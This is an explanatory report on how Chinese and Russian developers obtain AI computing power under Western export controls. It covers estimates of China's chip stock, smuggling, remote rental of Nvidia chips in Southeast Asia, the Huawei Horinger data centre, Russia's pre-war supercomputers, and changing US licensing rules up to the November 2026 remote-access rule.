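# How China and Russia could sustain AI research without Western cooperation: partners, channels and limits

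## What does frontier AI research need, and what have Western controls cut off?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the research needed to build them. In 2026 these models are mostly large language models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. Firms in the United States and China build almost all of them. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90 per cent.

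Since 2022 the United States and its allies have limited what China can buy for frontier AI research and barred Russia from buying a much wider range of goods. China builds models close to the frontier and makes some of its own chips, while Russia depends on imported models and chips. What either country could get elsewhere depends first on what the research requires.

### What goes into a model

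Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. A model starts as a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent frontier training run takes around 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), which companies spread over hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers use many times as much compute on experiments, abandoned approaches and models they never release as on the run that produces the finished model. After release, every answer to a user also takes compute, a stage known as inference.

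A country trying to keep up despite having fewer chips could in theory skip some of those experiments, because it can learn from what the leaders have already found. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, checked this against the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax put a relatively high share of its research compute into final training runs, as the theory predicts, but Z.ai did not. The only other company in the comparison was OpenAI, so the sample is too small to settle the question.

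AI data centres need electricity to run their chips and keep them cool. One AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a running microwave oven. According to Ostrovsky, less than half of the power in an AI data centre reaches the chips. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

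Data is what the model learns from: for a language model, a significant share of all the text on the internet, and after that smaller and more carefully chosen sets, including people's ratings of the model's answers. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is distillation, and USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) describes it as a way for the "student" model to avoid much of the training that the "teacher" needed, though the student usually ends up weaker. (The USCC is the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress and takes a hard line on Beijing.)

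Skilled people choose the experiments, clean the data and write the software that coordinates thousands of chips. Designing the chips depends on skilled people just as much. Grunewald and Phenicie report in *How AI Chips Are Made* that the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD have tens of thousands of employees, and that a leading AI chip takes a year or longer to design.

Frontier AI research also needs money, mainly for compute, which accounts for 54 to 62 per cent of total spending at the leading AI companies covered in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

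Most of these inputs are hard for a foreign government to withhold. Text is easy to copy, researchers can change countries, and China has its own power stations and capital. AI chips are easier to withhold because so few firms can make them.

### Inside an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The usual example is Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Its logic die is the piece of silicon whose transistors do the calculations. Five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit around the die, hold the model's numbers and supply them fast enough to keep it calculating. Advanced packaging joins the die and the memory on a shared base, with far denser connections than a circuit board allows.

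Each part has its own factory and its own bottleneck. The designer sends the chip design to a fabrication plant, or fab, which builds up the circuits layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, the fab shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, washes away part of the coating and etches the material underneath. After hundreds of such steps, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into dies, tests them and joins the good ones to their memory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips. Three firms, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make most of the HBM. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Older deep ultraviolet machines cannot be upgraded to EUV, since the optics and light sources are different. Such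 firms in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are often called "Western suppliers", although the last three places are in Asia.

Shortages of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, rather than of logic dies, held back AI chip output in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's HBM and of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity that year, but only about 12 per cent of the most advanced logic production. A country that learns to make a good logic die therefore still needs scarce HBM and advanced packaging to produce an AI chip.

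Fabs sell their manufacturing processes in generations called process nodes, such as "7 nanometres" or "5 nanometres". A smaller number means more transistors in the same area, but the number no longer measures anything on the chip, as Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense*. At the 5-nanometre node, the closest spacing is 48 nanometres between transistor gates and 36 nanometres between metal wires. Current frontier chips use nodes from 3 to 5 nanometres. Engineers design a chip for one particular process, using data that the fab provides, so a Chinese firm that can no longer use TSMC has to redo much of the design before a fab at home can make the chip.

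### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

Chips differ so much in power that a bare count tells little. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates from each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that developers now use widely:

H100e = number of chips × (8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 8-bit operations per second of one H100)

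The H100's figure is 1,979 trillion. The figure for Amazon's Trainium2 chip is 1,299 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). One Trainium2 is therefore worth 1,299 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.66, of an H100, and 100,000 of them are worth roughly 66,000 H100e.

The H100e is a useful but crude unit, because it is based on specifications and counts only arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 has the same logic die as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100e, but it is considerably better for inference because of its memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor) of 4.8 terabytes a second against 3.35. Global totals show a similar gap. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had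 grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

H100e also leaves out software. Most developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a rival chip may do less in practice than its specifications suggest until its own software matures. Since China's chipmakers lack CUDA and have trouble getting the best memory, H100e probably overstates their chips' performance. The chip counts are also uncertain, and the top of most of Epoch AI's ranges is about twice the bottom.

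### The controls on China

Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology may go to certain countries, companies or uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Allied governments also restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, of which EUV machines are the best-known example. The American rules on AI have changed direction more than once.

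- October 2022: the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China in general. Earlier measures had aimed at chipmaking equipment and particular companies.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the chip rules. From 17 November it also requires a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer is.
- December 2024: BIS adds HBM to the controlled goods, which hits Chinese chip designers as well as Chinese buyers of finished chips.
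- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule. It requires licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, sorts countries into tiers and covers the parameters of some closed models.
- May 2025: BIS, now under President Trump, says it will rescind the Diffusion Rule and will not enforce its new requirements in the meantime. The text stays on the books.
- January 2026: BIS begins to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse them.
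- May 2026: BIS states that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad never lapsed.
- June 2026: the Commerce Department orders Anthropic to obtain licences before it provides its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic cannot quickly tell foreign users from American ones, and switches the models off for everyone.

US rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H200 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets a ceiling of 21,000, with a second limit on memory bandwidth, and the H200 passes. Nvidia's newer GB200, at about 2.5 H100e, scores nearly 40,000 and exceeds the ceiling. BIS therefore opened the previous generation to China, though those chips are still strong.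 *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the American think tank IFP, describes the H200 as "essentially a memory-heavy version" of the H100.

The conditions are heavy. An American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Sales to China may not exceed half of the product's sales for use in the United States, and the applicant must show that American customers will not wait longer as a result. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The rule comes with a 25 per cent tariff on such chips as they pass through the United States. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads the rule and the tariff together as carrying out Trump's promise to allow the sales in return for a quarter of the revenue.

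On paper, a Chinese company has a better chance of getting a licence for an H200 in China than for one at a subsidiary in Malaysia. The easier treatment applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence for the Malaysian subsidiary, or for anyone re-exporting the chip to China from a third country.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned buyers still applied. Exporters had been unsure because the Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement into a new part of the regulations, and BIS had then stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. However, BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

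### The sanctions on Russia

Western restrictions on Russia are broader than those on China, which concentrate on advanced computing and the means of making it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments restricted its access to goods, finance and technology. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan keep a Common High Priority List of items that Russia's weapons industry needs. The list includes ordinary semiconductors, electronic circuits and machine tools, many of which China buys freely. The H200 opening does not extend to Russia.

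A Russian laboratory that finds a willing seller of chips must also find a bank willing to handle the payment. In June 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Moscow Exchange, which effectively ended dollar and euro trading there. USCC's *China-Russia Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that the yuan's share of foreign currency traded on the exchange then rose to 99.8 per cent.

### How each side explains the controls

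Washington's stated reason for its controls on China is national security, which it defines largely as staying ahead. BIS justifies the January 2026 rule by the need to maintain American "technological superiority", even though the rule loosens the controls. It says the rule's conditions should keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Western governments restrict Russia because of the war, and want to deny its arms industry parts and revenue.

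China's foreign ministry responded to the October 2022 rules by accusing Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. Moscow calls the sanctions illegal because the UN Security Council did not approve them. The USCC notes that both governments oppose sanctions in international bodies as violations of sovereignty. On chips, Washington and Beijing disagree less about the facts than their language suggests, since the United States says openly that it wants to keep its lead. They disagree about whether a lead in AI is a legitimate security interest or a disguised commercial one, which can't be settled with trade data.

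### Agreements, commerce and illicit trade

People who discuss how China and Russia get round the controls tend to use "partnership" for three different things, which involve different people and fail in different ways.

An agreement between states is good evidence of what their governments want, but poor evidence that any equipment or money has moved. At the summit between Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in May 2026, for example, Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom signed agreements with Chinese organisations on research into fusion, nuclear medicine, and photonic and quantum technologies.

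Ordinary commerce doesn't require such a promise. Much of it happens in third countries, which are neither the source of a controlled good nor its restricted destination. A Malaysian company might lawfully buy Nvidia chips, install them and rent customers remote access to them over a network. The US had no specific rule on remote access until November 2026. The company wants paying customers, and its government doesn't need to have a policy on Chinese AI.

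Illicit trade, or diversion, breaks the rules by moving controlled goods to a restricted buyer through shell companies, false labels and roundabout shipping routes. The USCC reports that Chinese companies labelled engines as "industrial refrigeration units" and sent them to a sanctioned Russian weapons maker. A government may be helping, ignoring the trade or unaware of it, and a seized shipment rarely shows which.

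The line between legal trade and diversion moves whenever Washington changes or reinterprets a rule. Some exporters may have taken the May 2025 announcement as permission to sell to Chinese-owned subsidiaries in places such as Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia. A year later *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to review such sales and consider reporting themselves. Whether a sale is illicit also depends on whose law applies. A Chinese firm that sells listed electronics to Russia may break American rules without breaking China's. It then risks secondary sanctions, penalties the United States places on firms in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned party. By August 2026 the US Treasury had sanctioned nearly 300 individuals and entities in China and Hong Kong over trade with Russia.

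## How much computing power do China and Russia have, and where did it come from?

Chinese companies and laboratories could use about 2.8 million H100e in spring 2026, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The author, Aqib Zakaria, added up the chips that Chinese users got through each route, and is confident only in the total's order of magnitude.

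| Source of the compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Sold by Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Used remotely in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

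The range for the total is roughly the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. The true total would be at either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the 90 per cent range for the total is narrower than the one in the table.

### Where the chips came from

The figures for legal purchases are the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies whose filings show how much they sold to China. Before the export controls of October 2022, Chinese customers bought nearly 200,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips (about 62,000 H100e). Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with roughly the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but slower connections between chips. It sold close to 120,000 of each before BIS restricted them in October 2023.

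Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025, equivalent to 224,000 H100e. That figure understates their usefulness for inference, at which ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100. AMD's chips add about 22,000 H100e. These figures exclude the H200s that BIS made eligible for export to China in January 2026, because nobody had confirmed those orders.

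Smugglers don't publish their sales, so ChinaTalk relied on Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer draws a value for each unknown quantity from a plausible range, repeats this many thousands of times, and shows how the results spread out. For 2024, ChinaTalk used the median from a simulation by CNAS, a Washington think tank, which was 140,000 chips, and assumed they were mostly H100s and H200s. For 2025, it ran its own simulation and got a median of 312,000 H100e. This was 30 per cent higher than its earlier median of 240,000, which it revised after news broke of an alleged plot by executives of Supermicro, an American server maker, to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

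Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the computing power from Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C, together equal to about 700,000 H100e. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head comes next with 70,500 H100e, then Cambricon with 44,000, and seven smaller companies share the rest. The chip counts are fairly reliable because they come from company reports. The chips' real performance is less certain because few outsiders have tested whether they reach their advertised speeds.

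Remote access is the largest item in the estimate, and ChinaTalk calls it "the mother of all uncertainties". Zakaria started from data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that links ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, with the American cloud company Oracle. He added ranges for projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, and used tender documents and press reports for sites in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. He then multiplied the result to allow for sites nobody has found. None of the four big American cloud providers would tell him what share of their compute serves Chinese firms.

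The distance between Chinese developers and these chips matters little for large training runs, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the building. ChinaTalk's doubt that developers can use the chips for such runs, which it bases on the delay in sending data over long distances, is therefore unconvincing. A reader made much the same objection under the article, and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

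### A check from the demand side

ChinaTalk also approached the question from the other end. Nick Corvino estimated how much work Chinese AI systems do and how many chips that work requires, and did not compare notes with Zakaria until both had finished. ChinaTalk gives the calculation as follows:

1. Answering every request to Chinese AI systems would keep 237,000 H100e running without a pause.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 per cent of the time, so China needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55, or about 431,000 H100e, for inference.
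3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip provides 2,336 hours a year if it works for four months at 80 per cent utilisation, which implies another 128,000 H100e.
4. The two together make about 558,000 H100e.
5. Only about 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are at work at any moment, so the full stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.20, or 2.8 million H100e.

Business customers are the largest item in the first step, at 50,000 H100e, a figure Corvino reached by assuming that Chinese business use is 40 per cent of the American level. About 300 million casual users, who might occasionally ask for a quick translation, together need only about 1,000 H100e. He is least confident in the 45,000 H100e he allowed for surveillance, military and industrial systems. For training, he started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model.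 He raised that by half because he suspects Chinese laboratories of under-reporting, then scaled it up to cover about twenty organisations and several kinds of model.

The match between the two totals is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends almost entirely on the 20 per cent used in the last step. Corvino took that figure from conversations and from figures others had proposed. Using 10 per cent instead gives 5.6 million, and using 30 per cent gives 1.9 million.

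Corvino's arithmetic also has a problem. He defines the 20 per cent as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but the figure he divides by it already includes idle chips. The chips in use would be the 237,000 for inference plus an average of about 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing that sum by 0.20 gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published result.

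An official Chinese figure may be a better check, at least on the chips inside the country. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, cited by another ChinaTalk reader, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese statistics on AI compute usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. ChinaTalk's three lines for chips inside China add up to 1.8 million, or 1.4 million without the smuggled ones. If the official figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast, it equals only about 800,000 H100e.

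### Why estimates of China's share run from 5 to 14 per cent

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 25 per cent. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e) implies a higher Chinese share, 14 per cent of the 20 million world total that it takes from Epoch AI.

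Most of this gap comes from differences in what Epoch AI and ChinaTalk count. Epoch AI's 5 per cent covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and it assigns every Huawei Ascend chip to Chinese customers because it has seen no sign of large sales abroad. It leaves out smuggled chips, smaller Chinese brands and anything Chinese companies rent overseas, since these data track who owns the chips rather than who uses them. In ChinaTalk's figures, legal purchases and Huawei's chips come to about 1.16 million H100e, or nearly 6 per cent of 20 million. Adding the smaller Chinese brands and smuggled chips raises the share to 9 per cent, and adding chips rented abroad raises it to 14 per cent. The two estimates are therefore close for the chips they both count, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its chip numbers from Epoch AI.

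Epoch AI also counts chips by the country where they end up, whoever owns them, so a server in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents counts towards Malaysia. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to China, including chips China makes itself, and 72 per cent to the United States. This estimate, from October 2026, uses customs records and data on domestic production. It may include some smuggled chips, since Chinese customs officers sometimes record servers whose departure the exporting country never logged.

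The smuggling figure in ChinaTalk's table may well be too low. Epoch AI's median estimate is somewhat higher, at 660,000 H100e through 2025, though the two ranges overlap widely. Using Epoch AI's median would raise the table's total to about 3 million.

The date of an estimate also matters, because the stock grows so fast. In October 2026 the think tank IFP, which wants tighter controls, put China's compute at 4.6 million H100e. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) gives this as the level at the time of the study, while *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) gives it as a forecast for the end of the year. Remote access makes up about 24 per cent of the total, or about 1.1 million H100e, hardly more than in ChinaTalk's spring estimate. Smuggled chips make up about 22 per cent, or about 1 million, more than twice ChinaTalk's figure. The remaining 2.5 million,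 which would be legal imports and Chinese chips, compares with less than 1.4 million in the spring.

정 adds the remote and smuggled shares and concludes that about 46 per cent of China's AI compute depends on Nvidia. The true share must be higher, because Chinese companies also own the A100s, H800s and H20s they bought legally. According to ServerNews, IFP itself expected American-designed chips to make up about 65 per cent of China's compute in 2027. IFP also expected China's total compute to reach 8.8 million H100e by the end of that year. That forecast assumed that remote access would keep growing as it had before the United States restricted it in November 2026.

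### China's largest data centres

A national total is a poor guide to how much compute a developer can put into one model. Developers prefer to train a large model on thousands of similar chips in one place, but China's chips are of many types and spread across several countries. The size of individual sites therefore matters too, and satellites can help measure it.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI sites in China. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units to work out how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. One of the three zones had so little cooling that they ruled out large numbers of AI chips there. The other two had four finished buildings in total, and coloured smears on the satellite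 images, caused by moving fan blades, helped show that three were running.

They then estimated which chips Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened. From this they put Horinger's total at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much compute. That is roughly as much as all the chips Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

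Of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed in depth, only two seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: a VNET site in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei's own campus in Wuhu. Horinger will grow slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 104,000 H100e by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028, when a building for Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips should open. An unconfirmed second phase could expand the campus to as many as 50 buildings.

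### Russia's pre-war machines

Russia's best-known AI computers date from before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and run on Nvidia chips. In 2021 Yandex, which operates the country's main search engine, built Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, with about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips in all. Sberbank, the largest Russian bank, opened Christofari in 2019 with the older V100 and Christofari Neo in 2021 with about 800 A100s. In November 2021 these were the five fastest Russian machines in the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers based on results their operators submit.

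At ChinaTalk's conversion rate of about 0.315 H100e per A100, the A100s in the four newer machines come to a little over 1,400 H100e. The V100s would add little. All these chips together have less than 2 per cent of the compute at Horinger.

This is only a lower bound on Russia's stock. Nvidia stopped shipping to Russia in March 2022, and a Russian company that has since bought chips through intermediaries has good reason to keep them out of a public ranking. Epoch AI's ownership data do not list Russia separately.

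Even the pre-war machines are enough to train a serious model. Working together, the A100s could in theory repeat DeepSeek's disclosed training run for V3 in about 80 days. In practice they would take longer, because the A100 lacks the 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek used. A recent frontier run of 10^26 calculations would take the same chips more than five years at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run.

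## Can Chinese companies rent advanced chips in Southeast Asia and elsewhere?

For years Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips abroad that they could not legally buy, and US law generally allowed this until November 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models this way. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a US licence to provide advanced chips to any foreign data centre that rents more than a few hundred of them to Chinese companies. How much China could lose depends on how much its companies were renting, which nobody has measured well, and on how far the United States can enforce the rule.

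### How the rental business works

A rented cluster usually involves three companies. A property or infrastructure company builds the data centre and arranges its power and cooling. A cloud operator buys the chips, then installs and runs them there. The customer uses the chips over a network and pays for the time. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

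Customers can rent by the hour or reserve capacity for years. At the end of October 2026, a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, cost $7.72 an hour to rent, according to an index quoted by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That comes to nearly $68,000 for a full year. Noah Tan of the Carnegie Endowment reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) that Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have often signed contracts for five to seven years. Contracts this long help operators borrow the money to buy the chips.

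The legal basis for these rentals was old advice about grid and cloud computing. BIS said in January 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity this way was not subject to US export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When a developer in Shanghai uses a chip in Johor, the chip stays in Malaysia and its owner does not change.

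The same reasoning covered data centres inside the United States. BIS could have attached conditions to the chips that foreign data centres bought, but it had little power over data centres in the United States, because selling a chip to a company there is not an export. Noah Tan suggests that Washington had reasons to leave the route open, since doing so kept customers for American firms, let the government watch what Chinese developers were doing, and left it a further restriction to threaten Beijing with. Critics argued that it made no sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow its rental. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman who sponsored a bill on the subject, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the controls.

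Unlike renting, buying these chips already required a licence for Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, so another company had to be the owner on paper. Buying and renting are easily confused, as in the case of Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of breaking the export rules to build its Kimi K3 model. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Acquiring the servers without a licence would have broken the rules, but using a Thai company's servers would normally have been legal at the time, unless that company had bought them on Moonshot's behalf. Moonshot did not respond to requests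 for comment.

### Who has rented what

ByteDance is probably the largest Chinese renter. According to SemiAnalysis, it is Oracle's biggest customer, and the two companies' largest joint cluster, in Southeast Asia, could reach the equivalent of about 250,000 B300s when finished. That would be more than 600,000 H100e. ByteDance also has access to Nvidia's latest chips through Aolani Cloud, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by ChinaTalk.

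Noah Tan's article gives firmer numbers for two smaller cases. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 a chip. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation (which includes the B200 and B300) in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science. If each chip has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, Tencent's deal comes to about 37,500 H100e and INF Tech's to about 5,750.

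At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, though this does not show that they obtained it. Most of the known customers are ordinary technology companies.

### What the host countries gain

Malaysia has gained the most and has the best figures. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing brought in RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of the country's total. Malaysia's trade minister counts 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports nearly US$100 billion of investment since 2021.

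Much of this is unrelated to Chinese AI. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and many data centres run online shops, social networks and office software. Across all industries, Malaysia approved about RM60 billion of investment from American companies in those nine months, and about RM38 billion each from China and Singapore. If Malaysia's government had to choose between Chinese tenants and American investors, it would have more money at stake with the Americans.

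Singapore has less room for large data centres, but many of the companies that own and finance them are based there. Its main interest is in protecting its reputation. A government spokesperson called Singapore "a trusted international business hub" and said that it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

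### Why estimates run from 670,000 to 9 million

The widest published range for the compute that Chinese companies could be renting is 670,000 to 9 million H100e, from the May 2026 post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026). The low and high figures measure different things.

The top figure, 9 million H100e, is an upper limit on supply. King started from the roughly 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates the main American chip designers sold from 2022 through 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left about 16 million. Subtracting the compute reserved for American frontier laboratories left about 11 million, and sorting through the smaller buyers that Epoch AI groups as "Other" reduced the total to 9 million. Chinese companies could be using all of that only if they were renting every available chip in the world.

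The bottom figure is the sum of what journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if those reports are accurate. But companies have little reason to announce such deals, so the total is more likely to be too low than too high. It also depends heavily on a few projects much larger than the Tencent and INF Tech deals, which together make up less than 7 per cent of it.

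ChinaTalk's central estimate of about 1 million H100e is more useful than King's lower figure because it allows for undiscovered deals. The two estimates use many of the same press reports, so their closeness is only weak evidence that they are accurate. Cloud providers could resolve the uncertainty by disclosing where their customers are headquartered, but no rule required them to do so before November 2026.

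### Can rented chips train a frontier model?

The size of the deals suggests that Chinese companies can rent advanced chips abroad. Tencent's rented B200s are equivalent to 37,500 H100s, which would complete a training run of 10^26 calculations in about 11 weeks at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed. Tencent could therefore attempt a run on the scale of recent frontier training runs if the chips are all in one place and it uses them for nothing else.

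INF Tech's cluster is too small for that. It would need about 17 months, and the model would be well behind by then. Noah Tan describes 2,300 chips as enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is fair for the largest models, but INF Tech's chips could repeat DeepSeek's disclosed training run for V3 in about three weeks.

Distance is unlikely to rule out large training runs abroad, contrary to ChinaTalk's concern. The developer has to send the training text only once and can then monitor the run over an ordinary connection. Fifteen trillion tokens (word fragments) take up about 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can transfer in around 13 hours. The finished model is much smaller, so it is quicker to send back. Noah Tan's account of Alibaba and ByteDance training their best models mainly in Southeast Asia is further evidence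 against ChinaTalk's view, although the companies have not confirmed it in detail.

China's data export rules, which a ChinaTalk reader thought a bigger obstacle, restrict part of the work. Two laws from 2021, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, limit what companies may send abroad. Under March 2024 regulations from the Cyberspace Administration of China, a company generally must pass a government security assessment before it exports "important data", or personal information on more than a million people within a year. For sensitive information, such as medical or financial records, the threshold is 10,000 people.

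A popular chatbot quickly passes a million users, so its developer would probably need approval to send their conversations to Johor for training. Public web pages, code and text written by other models raise fewer problems, and they make up most of a language model's training data. A developer could train the base model abroad and then refine it at home on Chinese users' conversations, which takes far fewer chips. The data rules are a more serious obstacle than distance, but they mainly limit which stages of training a company can move abroad.

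They may also affect where it serves its users. When a chip in Malaysia processes a question from a user in Beijing, the question leaves China, but serving a customer in Paris doesn't raise that problem. This fits Moonshot's search in Europe shortly before the US rule. The company wanted capacity mainly for inference but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

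*Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* (Tom's Hardware) lists the practical difficulties of renting: small allocations, queues, dependence on someone else's building schedule and less freedom to adapt the machines. Insiders told the Wall Street Journal that renting Blackwell chips had been costly and awkward. Tom's Hardware still expects that a developer with enough rented chips could train a model "without much hassle".

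Money limits how many advanced chips Chinese companies can rent. UBS, a Swiss bank, estimates that China's large cloud companies spent about $57 billion on capital investment in 2025, roughly a tenth of what their American counterparts spent. Even without export controls, Chinese developers would be bidding against much richer customers for the same foreign chips.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

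BIS published the rule on remote access in mid-November, and it took effect on the 19th. Unusually, BIS did not write it. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term here for what most people call AI.)

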